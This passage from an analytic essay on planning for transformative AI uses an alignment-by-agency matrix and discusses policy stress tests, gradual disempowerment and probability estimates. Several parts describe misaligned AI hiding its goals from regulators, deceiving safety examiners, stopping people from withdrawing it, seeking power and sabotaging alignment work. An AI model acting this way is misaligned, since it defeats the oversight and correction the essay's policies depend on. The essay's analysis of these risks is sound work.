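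The UK's health department tried this with three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health and care system would deploy it, govern it and benefit from it. The department compared the three scenarios under the same headings, including patients' experience, the workforce and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible.

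The department saved work by choosing only three scenarios, but it dropped both futures in which AI progress slows, so the exercise could not show what happens if hospitals reorganise around AI that never arrives. It also dropped Open Frontier, the nearest match for "misaligned, agency kept". That scenario was probably worth keeping, because a health service could easily spend years catching the mistakes of unreliable AI.

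A signpost is an observable event that suggests the world is moving towards one scenario. Pavel and colleagues take their approach from assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers described in 1993. Planners list the assumptions that a plan or scenario depends on, ask which could fail, and choose signposts that would show if one had failed. For example, the scenario where democracies lead depends on allies continuing to restrict chip exports together. If a major chip-making ally relaxed its controls, that would be a signpost that the scenario was becoming less plausible.

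*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an emergency. The emergency in each exercise is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI. Participants therefore practice asking what an event means for the longer term while they are busy dealing with it, which is when they are most likely to forget.

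Numerical assumptions are easier to monitor. CFG assumes that the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5-fold a year in Take-off. Outside analysts can estimate this growth, but CFG warns that computing power and capability needn't rise together.

A useful signpost must be more likely in one scenario than in the others. Growing use of AI in ministries doesn't qualify, because GO-Science expects adoption to increase in every scenario. A fall in how often officials override AI is a better signpost, because it happens in the Transformation Economy scenario. But it would also happen if AI made fewer mistakes. A government could distinguish these two explanations by planting errors in some of the AI's recommendations and counting how many of the errors officials catch.

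Signposts for misalignment are harder to find, and a government that waits for an unmistakable one may not get it in time. In GO-Science's Take-Off, incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work because the system is hiding its goals. In CFG's version, some researchers become uneasy because the models seem too perfect.

### Three policies in four futures

The following example is an illustration, with invented policies and verdicts. The mid-sized democracy that was planning for 2040 is considering three measures:

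- **Incident reporting:** AI developers and large users must tell a regulator within three days when an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does.
- **A licence for frontier training:** companies need a licence to train the most capable models and must pass outside safety tests to get it. The country has no such companies, so it runs the scheme jointly with countries that do.
- **Broad public ownership of AI income:** a public fund buys shares in AI companies around the world and pays every adult an equal dividend.

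For each future, the planning team asks whether people would be safer, better off or more able to make their own decisions with the policy than without it.

| Policy | Aligned, agency kept | Aligned, agency lost | Misaligned, agency kept | Misaligned, agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps a little: reveals misuse and ordinary faults | Fails: the systems work as intended, so there is little to report | Helps a lot: people can act on what they learn | Fails: nobody can act on the reports |
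| Licence for frontier training | Does slight harm: delays useful systems that were aligned anyway | Does harm: protects the few companies that already hold power | Helps a lot: the regulator can refuse dangerous systems | Fails: systems that hide their goals pass the tests |
| Public ownership of AI income | Helps: spreads the gains | Helps with income, fails on control | Helps with income, but does harm if voters protect profitable faulty systems | Fails: AI systems can stop the payments |

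The published scenarios offer some support for incident reporting. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead to much better technical safety. In "The Corked Bottle", one of Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, a large malfunction leads the United States and China to sign a treaty restricting AGI. An accident can only have such effects if people hear about it. But reporting doesn't address the gradual loss of agency in "aligned, agency lost".

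The licence has the widest range of results. In "misaligned, agency kept", it gives the regulator a chance to stop a dangerous system before anyone relies on it. In "aligned, agency lost", it could make things worse, because two American companies hold nearly the whole market in Transformation Economy and an expensive licence would help keep rivals out. In "misaligned, agency lost", it might also do harm, because an official certificate could persuade more ministries to trust a system that had deceived its examiners.

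Public ownership gives people income, which is not the same as agency. In "The cognitive revolution", most countries have a basic income, but AI systems shape most of what happens. Public ownership would still help a country like the UK in Transformation Economy, where most AI profits go abroad. The danger in "misaligned, agency kept" is political. If every adult receives payments from an AI company, a minister who wants to shut down its faulty product will have to justify the smaller payments that follow.

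The team can now improve the policies. Incident reporting would also be useful in "aligned, agency lost" if the team extended it to cover any public service that can no longer run without AI, and any office whose staff miss most of the planted errors. The licensing scheme could refuse new licences to a company that already dominates the market. The fund could give citizens votes as well as dividends, and invest outside AI so that switching off one system wouldn't cut everyone's income much.

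### Which conclusions need probabilities

Some conclusions hold however likely each future is. The extended form of incident reporting helps in three futures and does no harm in the fourth beyond its cost. If that cost is very small, the government can adopt the policy without settling how probable each future is. Decision theorists would call this dominance, meaning that one option is never worse than another and is better in at least one case. The team also knows that all three policies fail in "misaligned, agency lost", so any protection against that future has to work before it arrives.

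The licence is different because it helps in one future and does harm in two. Suppose the team gives it −1 point in "aligned, agency kept", −3 in "aligned, agency lost", +6 in "misaligned, agency kept" and 0 in "misaligned, agency lost". If the probabilities are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% respectively, the expected value is −0.3 − 0.9 + 1.2 + 0 = 0, so the licence makes no difference on average. If "misaligned, agency kept" is 10 percentage points more likely and "aligned, agency lost" is 10 points less likely, the expected value is +0.9. The opposite change makes it −0.9. Reasonable people could easily disagree by 10 points, and adding detail to the scenarios would not show who was right.

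These sums also leave out the licence's main purpose, which is to make misaligned AI less likely. A stress test only measures how the policy would perform if each future arrived. GO-Science tells teams to ask separately whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely. Suppose the licence moves one percentage point of probability from "misaligned, agency lost" to "aligned, agency kept", and the team considers the second future 200 points better than the first. That adds about 2 points, which is more than either change in the previous calculation. The case for the licence may therefore depend mostly on a small change in probability that the table doesn't show.

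GO-Science and CFG both chose not to give likelihoods, so their scenarios can help a government improve incident reporting but not decide whether to introduce the licence. Both still suggest some likelihoods. CFG's key takeaways include the claim that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". GO-Science observes that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures". It warns readers not to treat such findings as predictions, but a busy minister may well read "most futures" as "probably".

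## Can AI be aligned while people lose agency?

A two-axis matrix has a cell for every combination, including those that rarely happen. Alignment and human agency may go together. If aligned AI nearly always protected people's agency, the "aligned, agency lost" quadrant would be almost empty, and a government could concentrate on preventing misalignment.

Some researchers argue that AI which does what people intend would tend to weaken their agency. It might do so by changing what people want, or by removing institutions' reasons to care what people want.

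### AI that changes what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system that advises people every day will shape what they want, as upbringing, culture and politics already do. Their argument doesn't assume that AI systems lie, seek power or misunderstand anyone. Much alignment research treats a person's intention as a fixed starting point: the person wants something, the AI system provides it, and the person judges the result. This leaves out the system's influence on what the person wants next.

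People could lose control through this influence without noticing, because they might still feel in control. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action, and a person feels in control when the prediction matches what happens. A mismatch alerts people when someone else moves their arm. But if someone else influences their choice of goal, they still act on that goal and get the result they expected, so there is no mismatch.

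An intent-aligned system picks the action it predicts the person will approve, but its objective does not include the options the person will have later. Approval is also easier to predict when people want simple things, so a system that optimises for approval over many years may do better by simplifying what people want. The person is supposed to catch any harm, but becomes less able to judge the system's proposals as they grow more complex.

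Mitelut and colleagues measure agency by adding up the value of every goal that is still open to a person:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Here f(g) combines a goal's contribution to the person's wellbeing with their ability to achieve it. Suppose a student has five possible careers worth 10 points each, so F is 50. An AI career coach makes one of them worth 60 and closes off the other four. F rises to 60, although the student now has only one option. To prevent this, the paper multiplies the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. But the factor applies to the goal's new value, which is zero for a closed career, so closing a career incurs no penalty. Subtracting the size of each loss from F would work better, giving 60 − 40 = 20.

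In one of the paper's simple simulations, a simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding on average. Random outside influences raise and lower the value of each option over 10,000 steps, and the person keeps using all four. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person ends up choosing a single option almost all the time.

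Such a weak nudge matters because it keeps pushing in the same direction. If each random push moves a value up or down by one unit, 10,000 pushes typically leave it about 100 units from where it started, since 100 is the square root of 10,000. A nudge of 0.005 units at each step adds up to 50 units over the same period. After a million steps, the nudges add up to 5,000 units, compared with about 1,000 for the random pushes.

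The winning option isn't necessarily the best one. In another simulation, the AI system only watched the person choose among four options with equal average payoffs. It ranked one option first 31% of the time and another 18%, because some options' payoffs varied more than others'.

These results show that an aligned adviser could narrow someone's choices, but they are much weaker evidence that it would. Mitelut and colleagues describe the process as a necessary result of optimisation, yet they built the influence on values into the simulation and gave the simulated person no friends, no rival advisers and no capacity for boredom. The person also earned more in total with the AI system than without it, so one could argue that they had just found an option they preferred. A hard limit on how far the system could change any option's value largely prevented the narrowing, which suggests that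 developers could limit it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to pass them on. Once AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and those that still rely on people may lose to competitors that don't.

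In the economy, people would lose first their wages and then their say in investment decisions. In culture, AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. The state could run its offices and security forces without many citizens. *Position*, the version for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, points out that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. If AI companies paid 80% of the taxes in the democracy that is planning for 2040, a general strike there would cost the treasury little.

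When people lose agency in one area, they can lose it faster in others. For example, AI companies that dominate the economy can pay for media that make handing more decisions to AI seem sensible, and voters who believe those media may elect a government that does so. Nobody has to plan this, and every AI system involved may be doing what its user asked. The paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

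People could begin to lose agency before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects the assistant's values more than those of the humans on the team, they could win business from people working without AI, and important work would come to reflect human values less. This is plausible, although their study of conversations with Claude did not test it.

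### Would everybody lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He agrees that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everybody would. He thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. Jan Kulveit and some of his co-authors answered in the comments.

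The first disagreement is about money. Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, some of whom will still be people, and aligned AI can invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, they could save little, because developers could easily make more of them and competition would push their pay down towards their running costs. Governments could also tax that income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

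Kulveit replied that all these protections rely on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Owning something in name may also mean little. Kulveit's example was HM Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them.

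Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they decide what to buy. He also expects people harmed by AI content to visibly do badly, and others to copy those who flourish. But culture also shapes what people want to buy. Kulveit pointed out that people with almost no money can already influence some of the richest people in the world through anonymous social media accounts. Davidson found this interesting but noted that humans would own the AI systems producing the content, which weakens the comparison.

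The argument about the state is probably the most important. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, each could have a truthful, superintelligent adviser to warn them that they were about to lose power. Davidson can't see why so few people with so much at stake would fail to reach a deal. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands institutions, because the person at the top often serves the institution more than they direct it. A government's AI systems would be aligned with the state itself, and its leaders would end up approving whatever the systems produced. Aligning the systems with the president personally instead would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that.

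Davidson asked why the leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Another commenter pointed out a weakness in Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy. English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament and James II lost his throne. If AI systems gained power that way, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

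Leaders might also knowingly make a bad bargain. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines someone who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI system takes full control. Anyone who refused such a deal might fall behind those who accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson concludes that everybody could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also tried to construct the strongest case against his own view. In that story, AI companies stop offering truthful systems because the truth makes the companies look bad and customers prefer flattery. Governments want AI that justifies their decisions. A minority still insists on the truth, but it controls less than 1% of the world's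 wealth and can't persuade the rest. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it fairly unlikely, partly because companies' own employees would want honest systems, and partly because AI that is truthful where people can check it may be truthful elsewhere too.

### What concentrated power does to the matrix

Extreme concentration of power is one of the outcomes Davidson considers more likely. It also belongs in "aligned, agency lost" if the AI systems obey their owners. Davidson's guess is therefore mainly about who holds power in that quadrant. It would leave few likely outcomes there only if having any human in charge counted as humanity keeping its agency.

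*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a trade-off in which better alignment could reduce the risk that AI takes over but make it easier for a person to do so. An AGI that shares human goals has no reason to disempower humanity, but if it is aligned with thoughtless or malicious people, it also pursues their goals. For example, AI soldiers are of little use to an aspiring dictator unless they follow orders. Whoever controls such a system could use it to take control of everyone else, and if many people have access to one, any of them could try.

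### Is handing over decisions a loss?

Davidson also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in all these ways. He thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to give it control, and that handing over control might even increase people's effective control of events. For instance, a government that lets AI manage an epidemic may get much closer to what its citizens want than one that manages it badly by itself.

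This is a strong argument against treating every handover as a disaster, but it doesn't show that people keep their agency. If citizens can't take back control of the response to the next epidemic, the country belongs in "aligned, agency lost" however well the AI performs, though it may still be a good place to live. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could plan for a good future they don't control. But he considers this very hard to achieve, especially if they lose control by accident.

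### Competition and resistance

Much of the disagreement is about how far keeping people in charge puts a competitor at a disadvantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competitors that don't put power first will probably lose influence to those that do, which could end in catastrophe even with aligned AI. This outcome depends partly on whether the disadvantage is permanent.

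Suppose two AI companies start out the same size. One lets AI run everything and grows by 12% a year. The other keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 10%. After 20 years the first company is 43% larger, and after 100 years it is about six times as large. If keeping people in charge instead cost the second company 10% of its value once, without slowing its growth, it would stay 10% smaller. These numbers are invented, but a small permanent reduction in growth eventually outweighs a larger one-time loss.

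Davidson thinks owners could avoid most of the permanent cost by letting aligned AI make as much money as possible for them without checking in, and deciding only what to do with the proceeds. One of Kulveit's co-authors instead expects the trade-off between safety and performance to be so large that competition stops companies from using aligned AI, even after researchers know how to build it. If so, the likely result is "misaligned, agency lost".

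People might also resist. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Neither stopped the machines for long. But the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines two political blocs forming, one of people who depend on the AI industry for their living and one of people who have lost their work or autonomy. Kulveit and colleagues mention such a conflict only briefly and assume that AI-assisted security forces would prevent a revolution.

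Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that gradual disempowerment would be global and permanent. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government controls AI and public debate much more tightly, so different countries could end up in different quadrants. This is a good reason to make a matrix for one country at a time, though these differences are less reassuring for a country whose neighbours use AI without restraint.

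Few people have estimated how likely any of this is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the loss of human agency among its risks. One anonymous participant gave this risk a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, or 5% if society adopted practical safeguards, and cited gradual disempowerment as a reason. This single estimate doesn't separate aligned AI from misaligned AI.

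### How misaligned AI affects agency

The better-known argument is that misalignment would lead to people losing agency. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets it out in steps. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.

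The paper itself raises the objection that an agent may stand to gain from an action and still not take it. Plenty of people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it. Someone may occasionally bend their principles without abandoning them for a large reward. An AI system with mostly decent aims and a few bad ones might be similar. In that case, misalignment would often leave people's agency intact, and the degree of misalignment would matter a lot.

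*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that people can't easily be very sure that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a major existential risk, or very sure that it is no such risk at all. Agents have since attacked outside systems during tests. These incidents make it harder to argue that misaligned AI would never overstep its limits, but they did not show agents trying to rule anyone.

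Agency also affects alignment. People who can inspect, change or replace an AI system can correct its faults, so a country that keeps its agency in 2030 is more likely to have aligned AI in 2040. If a country's officials can no longer judge what AI does, they may not find out that it is misaligned. Correction also depends on institutions responding to people's feedback. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions are aligned enough with people for such feedback to work. A government that already ignores complaints about its human officials will probably ignore complaints about its AI too.

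People's economic usefulness also limits the damage that misalignment can do. In the comments on Davidson's notes, one participant observed that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens, and linked this to the governments' economic need for those citizens. If AI removes that need, the same degree of misalignment becomes more dangerous.

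The two axes can be linked by a common cause, even if neither directly influences the other. If AI companies are racing each other, they may cut back on safety testing while their customers, who are also under pressure, hand decisions to AI as fast as they can. Alignment and agency would then fall together.

### Capability and time

All of these links depend on how capable AI is:

| Link | AI is weaker than people at many tasks | AI is better than people at nearly everything |
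|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI weakens agency | People rely on its advice and lose practice, but employers and governments still need them | Institutions can manage without people, and the owners of AI can rule without their help |
| Aligned AI strengthens agency | People get better information and more done | AI can help people keep control, if its owners want that |
| Misaligned AI weakens agency | Faults are costly, but people can withdraw the system | The system may hide its aims and stop people from withdrawing it |
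| People with agency correct misaligned AI | Inspectors can check most of the work themselves | Inspectors need other AI systems to check it, and must know which ones to trust |

Greater capability therefore puts agency at risk in both columns of the matrix, though some kinds of capability matter more than others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews earlier accounts of how people could lose control. One singles out deception, programming and long-term planning, while another locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI system that predicts the weather better than any person lacks this combination, so people are unlikely to lose agency because its forecasts are misaligned.

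Capability might also make partial misalignment unstable. Davidson imagines millions of superintelligent AI systems working on alignment for years, thinking over 100 times as fast as people. If they are already fairly well aligned, they will produce systems that are better aligned still. If they aren't, they may sabotage the work or not bother with it. Either way, AI would move towards one end of the alignment axis. That would make "misaligned, agency kept" less likely to last, though Davidson allows that alignment might keep getting harder as AI becomes more intelligent.

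The agency axis needs a time dimension too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives effective human agency a value between 0 and 1 at each moment, where 0 means people have no meaningful agency. Suppose two countries both score 0.4 in 2040. One is recovering from an AI failure and retraining its officials, while the other has been losing skills for ten years. A matrix for 2040 puts them in the same place, but by 2060 they could be in opposite rows.

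Davidson sees the slowness of gradual disempowerment as a reason for optimism. He expects that once it has started, people will understand it much better, have powerful AI to help them respond, and become more motivated to stop it as they lose more. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on it until later and concentrating for now on AI takeovers and coups, which may give no second chance.

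He is probably right that people will know more later, but they may also be less able to act. Jedlička discusses how early choices become hard to reverse because of the money already spent, the routines built around them and the need to coordinate any change. In 1846, for example, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and the choice constrained everyone who built a railway afterwards. A country that has closed its medical schools because AI treats everyone would need many years to train new doctors, however much its citizens wanted them. A government could reasonably leave detailed policies until later and still protect now whatever would take longest to rebuild.

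### When the definition settles the answer

Kulveit and Davidson disagreed partly because they understood "aligned" differently. Kulveit used it to mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. If the word instead meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, Kulveit agreed that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment would involve misalignment or concentrated power. Davidson still disagreed after this clarification, and was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even under Kulveit's narrower definition.

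A planning team could easily make the "aligned, agency lost" scenario impossible by definition. Suppose the team defines aligned AI as AI that does what its users intend and respects everyone's right to make their own choices. Any system that took those choices away would then be misaligned. A country whose parliament passes whatever AI drafts would move from "aligned, agency lost" to "misaligned, agency lost", although nothing in the country had changed. A minister might conclude that solving alignment is enough to protect democracy, which would be true only because the definition makes protecting democracy part of alignment.

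Mitelut and colleagues argue that developers should treat preserving agency as a separate and primary goal, because safety research mostly relies on people to judge what AI does. This is their answer to the objection that intent alignment already includes agency, since someone who asks AI to cure cancer surely doesn't want it to take away people's control of their lives. Their argument is a good reason for planners, as well as developers, to measure agency separately.

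The quadrant in which AI is aligned but people lose agency is possible if alignment is defined narrowly, as following people's intentions. In gradual disempowerment, for example, each system may serve its own user, while together they produce a society that no user chose.

The agency axis can cause the same problem. If "agency kept" means people can correct any AI system whenever they like, a seriously misaligned system can exist only until somebody notices it, so "misaligned, agency kept" is a brief stage by definition. Planners can test their definitions by writing one short story for each mixed quadrant. If they can't write a story without breaking a definition, they should change the definition before concluding anything about the future.

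## Can the matrix say how likely each future is?

The four cells of a matrix are drawn the same size for convenience, so their size doesn't show how likely each scenario is. The traveller with a plane to catch also faces four scenarios and misses the plane in one of them, when the road is jammed and the flight leaves on time, but that doesn't make the chance of missing it 25%. If the road jams one day in ten, one flight in five leaves late, and the two are unrelated, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%. If storms cause both jams and delays, the chance is even lower.

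A team that wants probabilities for its quadrants therefore has to estimate how likely each end of each axis is and, as people tend to forget, how closely the two axes are connected.

### From two probabilities to four

Suppose the government planning for 2040 puts the probability that AI systems will be aligned at 0.7 and the probability that people will keep their agency at 0.5 (both figures are invented). Multiplying them to get 0.35 for "aligned, agency kept" is correct only if the two outcomes are independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change anyone's estimate of the other. They are almost certainly not independent, because alignment and agency affect each other and share causes.

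Without that assumption, call the probability of "aligned, agency kept" x. The other three follow by subtraction:

- Aligned, agency lost: 0.7 − x
- Misaligned, agency kept: 0.5 − x
- Misaligned, agency lost: 1 − x − (0.7 − x) − (0.5 − x) = x − 0.2

Because no probability can be negative, the second line means x is at most 0.5, and the third means it is at least 0.2. The government's two figures allow any value in that range. At one end, "misaligned, agency lost" is impossible, and at the other it has a probability of 0.3. So two ministers could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether the worst future is worth preparing for.

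To settle this, the team needs conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one outcome given another. Suppose it thinks people have a 0.65 chance of keeping their agency if AI is aligned, and a 0.15 chance if AI is misaligned:

| Quadrant | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, agency kept | 0.7 × 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Aligned, agency lost | 0.7 × 0.35 | 0.245 |
| Misaligned, agency kept | 0.3 × 0.15 | 0.045 |
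| Misaligned, agency lost | 0.3 × 0.85 | 0.255 |

The two "agency kept" cells add up to 50%, as they should. The probability of the worst future rises from 15% under independence to 25.5%, and the probability of "misaligned, agency kept" falls from 15% to 4.5%.

These differences can change a decision. The team that stress-tested a licence for training frontier models gave it −1, −3, +6 and 0 points in the four quadrants, in the order of the table. Its expected value is then −x − 3(0.7 − x) + 6(0.5 − x), which simplifies to 0.9 − 4x:

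| Assumption about the two axes | x | Expected value of the licence |
|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Independence | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| The conditional probabilities above | 0.455 | −0.92 |
| As much overlap as possible | 0.5 | −1.1 |

The licence is slightly worthwhile in the first row and harmful in the others, even though alignment has a probability of 0.7 and agency 0.5 in all of them. (The sum leaves out any effect the licence has on which future arrives.)

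On the same numbers, the probability that AI is aligned if people lose their agency is 0.245 ÷ 0.5 = 0.49. In this example, people are much more likely to lose their agency if AI is misaligned, but AI is also more likely to be aligned, so each case accounts for about half of the total probability of losing agency. If successful alignment research raised the probability of alignment to 0.9 and left the conditional probabilities unchanged, the probability of the worst future would fall from 25.5% to 8.5%. But the probability of "aligned, agency lost" would rise from 24.5% to 31.5%, so the overall chance that people keep their agency would improve only from 50% to 60%. A government with these beliefs would need a separate policy to protect agency, even if alignment research went well.

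### Moving the threshold

All of these figures depend on where the team draws the lines. The earlier definition counted agency as kept if staff could put a new law into effect within a month without AI. Suppose the team spreads its probabilities over how long the staff would actually need:

| Time needed without AI | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one month | 0.455 | 0.045 |
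| One to three months | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| Longer, or never | 0.140 | 0.180 |

The quadrant probabilities already worked out assume a threshold of one month. If a lawyer points out that parliament rarely needs anything done in under three months, and the team moves the threshold, the middle row shifts to the "agency kept" side. "Misaligned, agency kept" then rises from 4.5% to 12%, and the overall chance of keeping agency rises from 50% to 68%. Nobody's view of the future has changed, but anyone who hears only that the chance rose to 68% will probably think something has improved.

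The four probabilities add up to 1 only if transformative AI arrives, and the chance of that depends on what counts as transformative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel survey from April and May 2026, experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of being as important as agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance of being as important as the rise of humans. They thought it most likely, at 35%, that AI would be comparable to electricity. If only the two highest levels count as transformative, the chance of transformative AI is 35%. Multiplying each cell by 0.35 lowers "misaligned, agency lost" from 25.5% to about 9%. If the electricity level also counts, the chance rises to 70% and the same cell comes to about 18%.

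### When both outcomes come in degrees

A team might score alignment and agency instead of giving yes-or-no answers, and split each axis at its median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The four cells are then equally likely only if the two scores are unrelated.

Suppose both scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they have no tendency to move together and 1 means that they move in perfect step. The probability that both are high is then:

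P(both high) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π)

The formula can be derived from two independent scores, X and Z, that follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Plotted against each other, they form a cloud that looks the same from every direction, so the probability of landing in a wedge from the centre depends only on its angle. X is the alignment score, and the agency score is Y = rX + √(1 − r²)Z, which has correlation r with X. X is above zero in one half of the cloud, and Y is above zero in another half. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 90° plus the angle whose sine is r. Dividing the wedge's angle by the full circle gives the formula.

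At r = 0.5, that angle is 30°, so the wedge is 120°, or one third of the circle. By symmetry, both scores are low in another third, and the two mixed quadrants get one sixth each. At r = 0.9, the matching quadrants get about 43% each and the mixed quadrants about 7% each. If people handed over more decisions the better AI behaved, the correlation would be negative, and the mixed quadrants would be more likely than the matching ones. At r = −0.5, the mixed quadrants would get one third each.

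Nobody can measure r for alignment and agency, because that would take many outcomes and we will observe only one in 2040. The formula is still useful as a check on intuition. A team contradicts itself if it believes the axes are moderately correlated but treats its four scenarios as equally likely.

### The dispute over attaching probabilities

Many scenario planners prefer not to calculate these probabilities. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues argue that a good scenario is plausible rather than probable, and that planners turn to scenarios when nobody can judge what is probable. They start from the "ghost scenario", their term for the future implicit in managers' existing strategy, and write scenarios that contradict it.

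The British insurer Unum tried this in early 2025. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to employment from AI. The planners set that future beside three others for 2040, which differed in whether AI mainly replaced jobs or created skilled ones, and in how far the government intervened. If the exercise had included probabilities, the executives would presumably have given the highest one to the future they already expected and spent the meeting discussing it.

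That is a good reason to keep probabilities out of a workshop, but a weaker one for keeping them out of the decision that follows. On the scores above, the licence is worth having for its effects in the four futures only if x is below 0.225. A minister who introduces it for those effects is acting as if x were below 0.225, even if no one has given x a value.

Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. Their four families fit roughly on a two-axis matrix, with global or regional development on one axis and economic or environmental priorities on the other. The IPCC deliberately gave none of the scenarios a probability. Its next assessment projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100, and much of that range came from differences between the scenarios.

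In a commentary in *Nature* that May, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that policymakers could not judge how serious the danger was without knowing how likely the upper part of the range was. If experts declined to say, he argued, less informed readers would supply their own probabilities, perhaps by treating everything in the range as equally likely. That assumption is ambiguous, because if every level of emissions is equally likely and so is every response of the climate, a middling amount of warming is more likely than an extreme one, just as two dice are six times as likely to add up to 7 as to 12.

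Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain future*. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, whereas a society's history happens only once and depends on what people choose to do. They feared that expert estimates would hide the uncertainty by giving a false appearance of knowledge.

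The objection about choice is important, but conditional probabilities largely deal with it. A government can ask how likely each future is with the licence and without it, without predicting its own decision. The concern about false precision is harder to answer, and it applies even more to AI than to emissions. Demographers and energy analysts had long records of population and fuel use to work from, but nobody has a record of how often societies keep their agency after building transformative AI.

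Schneider seems to have been right about what readers would do. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that many studies had presented RCP8.5, a very high-emissions pathway from a later set of scenarios, as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly implausible. That pathway had no official probability either. This doesn't show that the experts' probabilities would have been any good.

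Granger Morgan and David Keith made a different criticism in *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases* (2008). A detailed storyline is one of countless possible paths, so its probability is practically zero, and only a range of outcomes can have a probability worth discussing. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. The earlier narrative about an AI system that sent hospital patients home too early is an example. If "misaligned, agency kept" has a probability of 0.045, the trouble has a one in ten chance of appearing first in hospitals, and a trade dispute has a one in five chance of delaying the replacement, the story's probability is down to 0.0009, or less than one in 1,000. The details about the nurses would lower it further. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to estimate probabilities for ranges of the outcomes that matter,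 and to look for the many different ways of reaching them.

That suggests a workable compromise for a matrix. The four stories don't need probabilities, since they are only examples of what a quadrant might contain, but the quadrants get them when a decision depends on them. Rough estimates can be enough. With the conditional probabilities used above, the licence has a negative expected value whenever the probability of alignment is more than about 35%, so a team that can't agree whether that probability is 50% or 80% can still agree on the licence.

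### What AI researchers have estimated

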